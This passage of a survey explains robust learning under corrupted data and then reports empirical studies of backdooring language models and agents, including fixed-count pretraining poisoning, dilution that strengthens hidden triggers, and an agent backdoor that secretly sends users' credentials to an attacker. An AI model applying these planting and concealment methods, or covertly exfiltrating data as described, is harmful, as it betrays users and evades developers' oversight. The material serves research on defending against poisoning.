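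- **Statistical queries.** They consider algorithms that see the data only through approximate averages, a class that includes many optimisation methods such as gradient descent. To get the error below a constant times σε, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or precision that would take an impractical number of records.
- **Low-degree polynomials.** They prove a similar barrier for tests that compute a polynomial of limited degree from the data.

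Neither result rules out every fast algorithm, but together they cover most known techniques. When the corruption rate is uniform, median regression is easy to compute and achieves an error of σ(√(p/n) + ε). Huber regression, a closely related method, comes within a logarithmic factor of that error even when an adversary chooses which responses to falsify after seeing all the data.

These results assume clean inputs. That is reasonable when the analyst chooses the inputs and asks others only for the responses, as when a hospital sends out scans for labelling, but not when an attacker writes whole records. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that median regression then has unbounded error even with one input, for the reason given under leverage. The assumption is also easy to overlook. They found that a purported 2020 proof that clean inputs bring no benefit was wrong because it let the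 adversary alter the inputs.

### Sources with known corruption rates

An analyst often knows that some records are more likely to be corrupted than others. A hospital, for example, may know that one laboratory is careful and another is sloppy. Chaudhuri and colleagues model this by giving each record i its own probability of corruption, λᵢ, which the analyst knows. The adversary sees the clean data and which records it may corrupt before choosing what to put in those records.

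The simplest task is to estimate the mean of a distribution whose values all lie within a distance r of the origin. Suppose the analyst averages only the records with λᵢ of at most t. If N(t) records qualify, random variation adds a squared error of order r²/N(t). The false records can pull the average by at most 2rt, which adds a squared error of order r²t². Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the best achievable squared error is of order r² times f(λ, 1), where

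f(λ, k) = min over t of [ k/|{i : λᵢ ≤ t}| + t² ].

The vertical bars denote the number of qualifying records. The formula means that choosing the best cutoff and ignoring every record above it is optimal up to a constant factor.

For example, take 1,000 records with a corruption rate of 1% and 9,000 with a rate of 20%.

| Records used | k/N(t) | t² | Total for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 cleaner ones | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
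| All 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0400 | 0.0401 |

Discarding 90% of the data makes the bound on the squared error about 36 times smaller. An analyst who knew only the global corruption rate of 18.1% could not do this. By the same formula, about 25 of the cleaner records would give the same bound as the whole dataset.

When there is more to estimate, the noisy records can be worth keeping. For the mean of a normal distribution in d dimensions, or a regression with d inputs, the cutoff method has a squared error of order f(λ, d), provided this is not too large. With d = 100, the cleaner records alone give 100/1,000 + 0.0001, or about 0.10, while using all the records gives 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. No one knows whether the cutoff method is the best possible here, because the proven lower bound is smaller by a factor of √d, or 10 in this example. Chaudhuri and colleagues suspect that giving each record its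 own weight could close some of the gap.

The analyst doesn't need exact rates. Estimates that understate the true rates by no more than a constant factor give the same guarantees up to constants, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that such estimates can often be made from past performance. But past performance is a poor guide to what an attacker will do next. Suppose someone takes over part of the careful laboratory and falsifies 300 of its 1,000 records, or 3% of the whole dataset. An analyst who relies on that laboratory alone now faces a squared error of order 0.001 + 0.09 = 0.091, whereas using all the data would have given about 0.044. Trusting one source makes it the best target for an attacker who can corrupt only a small share of the data, and methods that weight sources by trust have to deal with the same problem.

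The model also assumes that all clean records come from the same distribution. If the sloppy laboratory is the only one that tests for the rare disease, discarding its data removes the disease from the dataset.

### A cap on the rate at every input

Massart noise, a model from learning theory, limits the local corruption rate directly. The inputs are clean, and each label is flipped independently with probability η(x), which can vary from input to input but never exceeds a cap η below 1/2. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) traces an equivalent model to Sloan (1988), who called it malicious misclassification noise.

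*Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) places Massart noise between two older models. In random classification noise, every label has the same chance of being flipped. In the agnostic model, an adversary may flip any small fraction of the labels, so it can reverse every label in a small group. Massart noise lets the corruption rate vary from point to point but rules out that reversal, because the true label is always the more likely one.

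With enough data and unlimited computing time, a learner can therefore find the true rule. That rule still disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate equal to the average of η(x), which is the global corruption rate. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) gives this average as the lowest error that any learner can reach.

Efficient learners do worse. Most of the work concerns halfspaces, rules that label an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. For three decades, nobody knew an efficient algorithm that could guarantee even 49% error when the corruption rate was capped at 1%. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives the first efficient algorithm with a good guarantee. For any distribution of inputs, its error is at most the cap, η, plus an arbitrarily small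 amount.

η is the maximum corruption rate at any point, not the average. Suppose labels are wrong 40% of the time for 2.5% of patients and never wrong for the others. The overall corruption rate and the lowest possible error are then both 1%, but the efficient algorithm guarantees only an error of at most about 40%. If every label had a 40% chance of being flipped, that guarantee would be nearly the best possible, so the gap exists only because the corruption rate varies between patients.

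This gap probably can't be closed in general. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) proves that no efficient algorithm can bound its error in terms of the lowest possible error for every distribution of inputs, assuming the standard cryptographic problem Learning with Errors is hard enough. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) gives evidence that beating η is hard even when very few labels are at risk of being flipped.

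Learning is easier when the distribution of inputs is known. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) presents an algorithm that first tests the data to check that the inputs are normally distributed, and gets close to the lowest possible error when they are. The amount of data it needs rises steeply as the cap on the corruption rate approaches 1/2 or as the required accuracy increases.

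The models in this section can be ordered roughly by how much freedom they give the adversary over the local rate.

| Model | Limit on the local rate | Error left with unlimited data | How an attacker could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted noise term, clean inputs | ε everywhere, with the same false noise everywhere | None | Tailor false responses to the input |
| Uniform rate, clean inputs | ε at every input | None, but probably not efficiently | Concentrate on extreme inputs |
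| Massart noise | At most η at every input | None, or up to η in the noisy labels for efficient algorithms | Reverse most labels in one group |
| Average rate only, clean inputs | Averages ε, and can reach 1 | Order σε | Falsify inputs too, which defeats median regression |

The known-rates model does not fit into this ordering because it assigns corruption rates to sources rather than to inputs. An attacker violates its assumptions by corrupting a source that the analyst believes is clean.

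Massart's cap is the assumption most relevant to rare groups, but an attacker can do a lot of damage while staying within it. Suppose each label on the hospital's rare disease independently has a 49% chance of being false, and the right answer is the same for all 2,000 patients. True labels would outnumber false ones by 40 on average, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 45, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer nearly one time in five.

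## Learning when the adversary knows which input it wants to corrupt

In the models so far, the adversary corrupts the data once, and the learner uses the same corrupted data for every input. An attacker who wants one loan approved or one patient misdiagnosed has an easier task, because they can use their whole corruption budget on that input. Learning theorists call this instance-targeted poisoning.

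### The rules of the game

Chornomaz and colleagues describe the problem as a game between an adversary and a learner:

1. The adversary picks a distribution of labelled examples.
2. Chance draws n training examples and one target example from that distribution, all independently.
3. The adversary sees the training examples and the target, including the target's true label. It then changes up to ηn of the training examples however it likes.
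4. The learner sees the changed training set but not the target, and produces a rule for labelling inputs.
5. The learner wins if its rule labels the target correctly.

The learner's error is the probability that the best attack causes a mistake on a randomly chosen target. An error of 10% means that an adversary could cause a mistake on about one input in ten by targeting that input. These mistakes would not all happen at once, because each attack is tailored to one target. The error is still an average over inputs, whereas a real attacker chooses a valuable target and succeeds whenever that target is vulnerable.

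Suppose a hospital has 100,000 correct records and an adversary can change 100 of them, so η is 0.1%. There are 99 rare conditions with 190 records each, and the remaining records all concern one common condition. Each condition has one right treatment, which the learner finds by majority vote among the records for that condition.

Reversing the vote on a rare condition takes 96 changes. An adversary who doesn't know which patient will come next can therefore reverse the vote on only one rare condition, which affects 0.19% of patients. An adversary who knows the next patient's condition can reverse the vote on any of the 99 rare conditions, so the attack works for 18.8% of patients.

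### VC dimension and the d-coin problem

Knowing the target helped the adversary so much because the learner had to learn about each condition separately. Learning theorists measure how much a learner has to learn separately by the VC dimension, d, of the set of rules it considers. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

For example, the rules that call a patient ill if a test score is above some threshold have VC dimension 1. They can label any one score either way, but no threshold labels the lower of two scores ill and the higher one healthy. The VC dimension is m + 1 for halfspaces in m dimensions, and 100 for the hospital if each condition has two possible treatments.

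Chornomaz and colleagues study the general case using d coins, each with its own unknown chance of landing heads. Each training example is one toss of a randomly chosen coin, and the learner must predict one more toss of one of the coins, the target. Each coin gets about n/d of the n training tosses. An adversary who knows the target makes all ηn changes to that coin's tosses, so it corrupts a share dη of them. This is the earlier calculation for rare groups, applied to the target coin.

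With 100 coins, 100,000 tosses and a global corruption rate of η = 0.1%, each coin has about 1,000 tosses and the adversary can change 100 tosses in total. If all 100 are tosses of the target coin, the local corruption rate on that coin is about 10%.

If an adversary changes 100 of 1,000 coin tosses, the damage depends on the coin. If the coin always lands the same way, the 900 unchanged tosses still give the correct majority. If it is fair, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by only about 32, so 100 changes can easily reverse the majority. The theory therefore treats problems with a perfect rule separately from problems without one.

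### When some rule is perfect

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that if one of the learner's rules is always right, the best achievable worst-case error is of order dη, and that a deterministic learner can achieve it. Under nasty noise, where the adversary doesn't know the target input, the corresponding error is 2η, regardless of d.

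The hard case resembles the hospital example. One input is common, and each of the d − 1 others makes up η/2 of the data. Each rare input appears about ηn/2 times in the training set, so the adversary can usually change every example of it. The other examples carry no information about its label, so the learner can only guess. Together, the rare inputs make up η(d − 1)/2 of the data, which is of order dη.

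For a learner that takes a separate vote on each input, the error can't be much higher because the adversary can outvote the correct label only on inputs that each make up less than about 2η of the data. There are at most d such inputs, so they cover at most about 2dη in total. For other sets of rules, Hanneke and colleagues split the data into about 7ηn blocks, train a rule on each and take a majority vote. The adversary's ηn changes can affect only about a seventh of the blocks.

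The constants in the proven upper and lower bounds are far apart, and Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise them. The error is at most 42dη, and in the worst case it is at least the smaller of dη/32 and 1%. With d = 100 and η = 0.1%, the lower bound is 0.3% and the upper bound is above 100%. A learner can always get an error of 50% by guessing, so the upper bound is useful only when dη is below about 1.2%.

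### When no rule is perfect

In many problems, even the best rule makes some errors, as when two patients with identical records have different outcomes. Theorists then measure excess error, the learner's error under attack minus the best rule's error. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable excess error is of order √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. When dη is 1%, its square root is 10%, so noisy labels give the adversary much more power.

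Nearly fair coins are the reason for the square root. Take a single coin and a 1% budget:

1. Suppose the learner always predicts tails if the coin lands heads 40% of the time, and always predicts heads if it lands heads 60% of the time.
2. Between those two points, the learner's chance of predicting heads rises from 0 to 100%. The range contains ten steps of two percentage points each, so the chance must rise by at least ten points within one of the steps.
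3. The adversary picks a coin in the middle of that step. If the target toss is heads, it changes 1% of the tosses to make heads look one point less likely. If the target is tails, it makes heads look one point more likely.
4. The learner therefore leans towards tails when heads is right, and towards heads when tails is right. This adds at least five percentage points to its error.

A learner could avoid such steep steps by changing its prediction more gradually, but then it would make more mistakes on clearly biased coins. The best compromise has an excess error of order √η. With d coins, the budget on the target coin is dη, so the excess error is of order √(dη). To stop the learner from inferring one coin's bias from the others, Chornomaz and colleagues draw each bias independently at random.

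The constants in the two bounds are again far apart. The worst-case excess error is at least √(dη)/36 and at most 36√(dη)·log(e/(dη)). For the 100 coins above, the lower bound is 0.9 percentage points. The upper bound is below 50% only when dη is less than about one in a million.

### Why randomised learners do better

A majority vote over all the data does very badly against this adversary. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 50. A 1% budget allows 100 changes, so the adversary can turn the majority against the target toss about 98% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. More data makes the vote even less safe. With a million tosses, the standard deviation is 500 and the budget is 10,000 changes.

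A learner can protect itself by ignoring most of the data. Suppose it picks 101 of the 10,000 tosses at random and takes their majority. An adversary who can't see which tosses it picked can only shift the overall share of heads from 50% to 49%, which changes about one of the 101 tosses. The learner's error is then about 58% instead of 98%. Chornomaz and colleagues show that a subsample of about 1/η tosses gives an excess error of order √η. But a small subsample sometimes has the wrong majority even when nobody attacks.

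Subsampling doesn't work as well for richer sets of rules, because a learner trained on few examples may switch to a very different rule after one or two changes. Chornomaz and colleagues instead borrow a method from differential privacy, a field that limits how much any one record can affect a result. The learner picks a rule h at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−t·L(h)),

where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Changing a share η of the examples changes L(h) by at most η, so it changes each rule's probability by a factor of at most exp(2tη).

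A small t limits the adversary's influence but makes the learner pick poor rules more often. With M rules, the resulting extra error is at most (log M)/t. This error and the error due to the adversary balance at t = √((log M)/η), where their total is of order √(η log M). If there are infinitely many rules, the learner first uses a small random subsample to choose a finite set that represents them well. This replaces log M with d, up to logarithmic factors.

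The adversary must not see which 101 tosses the learner picked, or it could reverse their majority every time. The learner can more safely work out the probability q that its random method would predict heads, draw a random number r between 0 and 1, and predict heads if r is at most q. In the example, the adversary can lower q from 50% to 42%. Most values of r give the same prediction for both values of q, so even an adversary that knows r can change the prediction only if r falls between 0.42 and 0.50, which happens 8% of the time.

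Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any randomised learner can be converted in this way and keep its guarantee even if the adversary sees r. Fixing r makes the learner deterministic, but the adversary has to choose the distribution before the learner draws r, so it can't pick one for which that r is bad.

### How badly deterministic learners fail

For deterministic learners, Hanneke and colleagues prove a result that applies to any set of at least two rules. For every such learner there is a distribution on which the adversary can force an error of at least

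2·OPT + Ω(η′) − O(1/n).

OPT is the error of the best rule, Ω(η′) means at least a constant times η′, and O(1/n) means at most a constant times 1/n. The adversary's budget is η′ plus a term of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms.

Chornomaz and colleagues describe the same result as forcing an error close to 1. Both descriptions are correct, because the proof establishes more than the theorem states. Its attack makes the learner err with probability 1 − O(1/n) on a distribution where OPT is at most 1/2 − η′. An error near 1 is about twice OPT when OPT is near 1/2, and more than twice OPT when OPT is smaller. For example, the majority vote on a fair coin has an error near 1 when the best rule has an error of 1/2.

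Deterministic learners can still do well when labels are fairly reliable. Hanneke and colleagues give one whose error is at most C·OPT + O(dη), where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. This bound can be useful when OPT and dη are both small, but not when OPT is near 1/2.

### Attacks that need about √m changes

An adversary can reverse the majority in almost any sample of m fair coin tosses by changing a few times √m of them, because the number of heads has a standard deviation of √m/2. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a similar result for any deterministic learner.

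Pick an input, and let a be the probability that the learner gets it wrong when trained on m random clean examples. The adversary can raise this probability to at least 1 − γ by changing at most √(m·ln(1/(aγ))) examples. It doesn't need false labels, because every replacement is a correctly labelled example. The proof is short:

1. Call a training set bad if it makes the learner wrong about the chosen input. A random training set is bad with probability a.
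2. Some training sets are more than b changes away from every bad one. By a standard theorem on concentration of measure, which concerns how independent random draws vary, the probability of getting such a set is at most exp(−b²/m)/a.
3. Setting this equal to γ and solving for b gives the formula.

The table shows the number of changes needed to raise the chance of error on an input from 1% to 99%.

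| Training examples | Changes needed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 300 | 3% |
| 1 million | About 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 billion | About 96,000 | 0.01% |

The adversary must see the whole training set and be able to replace any part of it. The theorem proves only that suitable changes exist and doesn't give a quick way to find them.

The number of changes the attack needs depends only weakly on the initial chance of error, which appears inside a logarithm. Lowering that chance from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of changes by only about 40%. But the theorem doesn't cover an input that the learner always gets right, such as a condition with a thousand consistent records decided by majority vote. Hanneke and colleagues also note that results of this kind don't establish what fraction of inputs is vulnerable.

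### Budgets that become a negligible share of the data

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) gives a more encouraging result for problems where a perfect rule exists. If such a problem can be learned without an attack, it can also be learned under instance-targeted poisoning, provided the number of changes b grows more slowly than the number of examples m.

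When an adversary can change up to b of the m training examples, a simple learner can train on a random subsample of √(m/b) examples. The chance that the subsample contains any changed example is at most √(b/m). With a million examples and 100 changes, the learner uses only 100 examples and avoids all the changed ones at least 99% of the time. As m grows relative to b, the subsample gets larger and the bound on this chance gets smaller. If the adversary can see the learner's random choices, a majority vote over separately trained models works instead.

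This is compatible with the attack of Mahloujifar and colleagues, even though √m also grows more slowly than m. As m grows, the voting learner's chance of error without an attack becomes so small on most inputs that √m changes are no longer enough for the attack to succeed. The inputs that remain vulnerable make up a shrinking share. An input with few clean examples may be among the last to become safe, and a guarantee about most inputs does not cover it.

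Gao and colleagues show that an adversary who can corrupt a constant share of the data can sometimes push the expected error up to 1. The later rate of dη makes this more precise, since a constant share does little harm when it is far below 1/d but can be disastrous otherwise.

### The lethal dose conjecture

These learning guarantees all average over targets. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a separate limit for each input. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict an input's label reliably. According to the conjecture, no learner trained on N examples can then tolerate more than order N/n poisoned ones. Above that limit, an adversary who can add and remove examples could make the learner do no better than chance on that input.

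The main argument compares two distributions that imply different labels for the input. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event.

- To tell the distributions apart, a learner needs at least order 1/δ examples.
- To make data from one look exactly like data from the other, an adversary needs to change a share δ of the examples on average.

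So if n is about 1/δ, the lethal dose is about N/n.

Wang and colleagues analyse three kinds of problem. They consider only learners that satisfy certain fairness conditions between labels. These conditions exclude a learner that always answers "healthy" whatever the data.

| Problem | Clean examples needed | Poisoned share that defeats any learner |
|---|---|---|
| Match k known clusters to k labels | Order k | Order 1/k |
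| Memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs | Order m | Order 1/m |
| Tell apart k classes with normally distributed inputs | At least order k/Δ | Order Δ/k |

In the last row, Δ is a distance between distributions, and it is small when the input is almost equally close to the centres of two classes.

The first two problems support the conjecture well, because a learner needs only one relevant example to determine the answer. The result for normal distributions is weaker, since it shows only that a learner needs at least k/Δ examples. The learner may need many more when Δ is small.

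As stated, the conjecture can't hold for inputs with nearly even labels. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a majority vote needs about 2,500 clean tosses to be right 84% of the time, so the conjecture predicts a lethal dose of order 400 in a million tosses. But a vote over all million tosses can survive nearly 10,000 changes. If the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, the vote needs about 250,000 clean tosses for the same accuracy. The predicted dose in 100 million tosses is again about 400, while a vote over all of them can survive nearly 100,000 changes. The gap keeps growing as the coin gets closer to fair, so no constant factor can close it.

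This problem doesn't arise for rare inputs with consistent labels, which resemble the memorisation problem. If a condition appears once in 5,000 records and other conditions reveal nothing about it, a learner needs about 5,000 records to see one case. A hospital with 100,000 records has about 20 cases, and the lethal dose is also on the order of 20. Adding 100,000 records on other conditions doubles both N and n, so the dose stays the same. To raise the dose, the hospital needs more records on that condition or a learner that can apply what it has learned from other conditions.

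### Worst cases and typical models

Chornomaz and colleagues show that more data does not reliably eliminate the excess error. For every learner, there is a single distribution on which this error is of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes. However, a lower-bound proof can use whatever data are hardest for the learner, and real data may look nothing like that distribution.

Gao and colleagues analysed a case that is easier for the learner, in which the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and a flat boundary through the centre separates the labels. The adversary must change on the order of 1/√d of the examples to prevent learning, compared with 1/d in the worst case. With 10,000 dimensions, that is 1% instead of 0.01%, ignoring constants.

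The bounds based on VC dimension are even less informative for large neural networks, whose VC dimension is typically at least on the order of the number of adjustable weights. As a result, dη can be far above 1 even when the adversary controls a tiny share of the data. The upper bounds then guarantee nothing, and the lower bounds show only that some bad distribution exists. The adversary in these theorems also knows the learner, the distribution and every training example, whereas someone who posts false documents online may know very little about the rest of the data.

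Gao and colleagues found some experimental evidence that ordinary models are vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They tested nearest-neighbour methods, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real datasets. The more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. They suggest this is because complex models fit the training data more closely, so an adversary can more easily cause an error on a particular input. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two standard techniques against overfitting, did not help.

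If memorisation is the cause, it will be hard to remove without losing accuracy on rare inputs. When other examples give no information about an input, a model can only get it right by remembering the few examples of that input it has seen.

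## Whether the number or the share of poisoned training examples matters

An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that nobody else uses, so the model sees no clean examples of the target input. The amount of poison needed depends on whether the backdoor requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. If the share matters, larger language models are safer because developers train them on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poison. If the number matters, extra text doesn't protect the model and gives the attacker more places to plant documents.

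In earlier experiments on pretraining, when a language model learns from a huge body of general text, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), 0.1% could be more than 150,000 poisoned documents.

### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents in increasing amounts of clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.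 In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

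The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the share had mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, so the largest model might have needed less poison, which could have cancelled out a real protective effect of its extra clean data. The runs with half and double the data help to rule this out, because the attack worked about equally well across a fourfold range of data with model size held fixed. But that range is much smaller than the twentyfold difference in data between the smallest and largest models.

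### Other behaviours and later training

The same researchers varied the amount of clean data more widely in fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in all three cases. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The results were similar when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present.

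The number of poisoned examples needed is only nearly constant. In a curve fitted to the fine-tuning results, it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is hardly any growth, though Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit as well. Training settings made a bigger difference. When they reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

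They also tested the German backdoor in pretraining by resuming training from a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In another test, they started from versions already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean data. All three learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches.

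Those four batches held about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than the 250 documents that sufficed when scattered. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different behaviours and learning rates, but a more careful test also found that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when more of them were packed into each poisoned batch. A model updates its weights once per batch, and the researchers suspect that it has to take a certain number of update steps on poisoned data. So although an attacker gains by concentrating poison on one kind of input, packing it into a few batches means more of it is needed. This probably matters little in practice, since an attacker who plants documents on the web can't choose which batch they end up in.

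Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but at different speeds, even among those that started near 100% success. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 further clean examples removed the backdoor almost completely. Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5 backdoor to below 30%, and similar training brought that of the Pythia backdoor close to zero. But a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may not have such examples. The experiments show that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but not that it would survive in a finished product.

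### Why clean data don't dilute a trigger

The local corruption rate is a likely explanation. If no clean document contains the trigger, the local rate for the trigger is 100%, and adding more clean documents without the trigger doesn't lower it.

The local corruption rate would be lower for a more common phrase. At the average length of the poisoned documents, 260 billion tokens make about 155 million documents. The table shows what this rate would be with 250 poisoned documents, for phrases of different frequency.

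| How often the phrase occurs in clean text | Clean documents with the phrase | Local rate | Local rate with twice the clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Once in a million documents | 155 | 62% | 45% |
| Once in 10,000 documents | 15,500 | 1.6% | 0.8% |

On this account, a larger dataset protects phrases that people actually use, but not phrases that only the attacker uses. Souly and colleagues tested only phrases of the second kind.

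The runs with 100 poisoned documents failed even though their local rate was also close to 100%, so a high local rate can't be the whole explanation. The model must see enough poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, and not too many clean examples that contradict it. Clean text without the trigger has little effect on either condition.

Diluting poisoned examples with clean ones sometimes helps the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed the lists with 100,000 others that the original model had written for other users, a model fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt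 mentioned Michael, and never in the control prompts.

The extra training time doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps had no effect. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate was zero at the lowest and highest shares of poison and peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned.

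Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model:

1. Every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data can't reveal which of them goes with German.
2. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, favours linking German to the task. The test questions are about other things, so the German doesn't show up in the answers.
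3. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait. They rule out the task as the explanation, which leaves the name.

Unrelated instructions did not produce the effect, so the clean data must resemble the poison. The effect is also not universal, since in one run another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone.

The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models on outdated bird names, which can make a model write as if it lived in the 19th century. Gemma wrote this way in 77% of its answers to Michael when trained on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, but in only 8% when a dataset of the same size contained 100 poisoned examples.

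### Behaviours that take more poison

The threshold of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied a more complicated one in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Once the system date reached 2026, the agent did what the user asked but also sent the user's credentials to an attacker, without mentioning this in its reply.

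They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the 2026 date. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. When they grouped the runs by the share of poisoned examples instead, they found no steady trend.

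This supports Souly and colleagues' claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, though the number here is several times larger. It also shows that a local corruption rate of 100% is not sufficient, since every training example dated 2026 was poisoned in all runs, including those that failed.

Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. Four runs with the same data and almost identical training losses had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. A single threshold is therefore a simplification, and a developer can't treat 749 poisoned examples as safe.

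The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. This fits the explanation in *Homeopathic Learning*, since clean examples teach the model to associate the behaviour with the trigger and not the task. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may benefit from a low share.

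Poison added during pretraining has to remain effective after everything the developer does later. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which up to 0.1% was poison, and then trained them on clean data to act as agents. The backdoor made the agents run a command that downloaded and ran an attacker's program. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent ran the command at least once.

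When the trigger was a rare string, the attack on the largest model (4 billion parameters) succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts. The poison totaled 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in the 250 documents that made models write gibberish. With a more natural trigger, a file path containing a particular company's name, the success rate reached 92.7%. The two triggers were tested with different prompts, so the gap may not be due to the trigger alone. Some attacks still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

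All three models trained on the same amount of text, so doubling the number of poisoned documents would also double their share, and these experiments can't separate the two effects. With both held fixed, larger models were more vulnerable to the file-path trigger. Its success rate rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. None of these pretraining experiments went beyond 13 billion parameters, though, and the leading models are probably much larger.

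An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of being included. Getting 250 into the data would then take about 190,000 attempts, which the study considers feasible with automated commenting. The attacker is therefore limited by the number of attempts, which can be hundreds of times the number of poisoned documents that end up in the training data.

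### Attacks on ordinary inputs

An attacker who wants to mislead people about a real disease or company can't rely on a secret trigger, because the users write the prompts. The model has usually also seen clean examples on the subject. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Jagielski and colleagues, had described this kind of attack by 2021, which targets a naturally occurring group of inputs. To keep the poisoned share of the group's examples the same as the dataset grows, the attacker must add poisoned examples in proportion to the group's clean ones.

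Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, found this pattern in models that generate images from text. They wanted a model to draw the wrong thing when a user asked for an ordinary concept, such as a cat when the user asked for a dog. This is possible because even a huge dataset contains few images of any one concept, a weakness they called concept sparsity. In a standard dataset of 600 million images, 0.04% of captions mention "fantasy". Even when they also counted captions with related words, more than 92% of concepts each accounted for less than 0.2% of the images.

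One experiment used a model trained from scratch on a million images, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each target concept. Adding 500 mislabelled images, about 18% of the resulting total for a concept, made the model draw the wrong thing 82% of the time, as judged by people. With images optimised for the attack, the number needed for 90% success grew linearly with the number of clean images related to the concept, and averaged about 2% of that number.

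Poisoned examples can outweigh clean ones even when heavily outnumbered. Shan and colleagues attribute this to ordinary images being varied and pulling the model in different directions, while optimised poison images all pull it in the same direction. A local corruption rate counts examples, so it understates the effect of poison when each poisoned example has more influence than a clean one.

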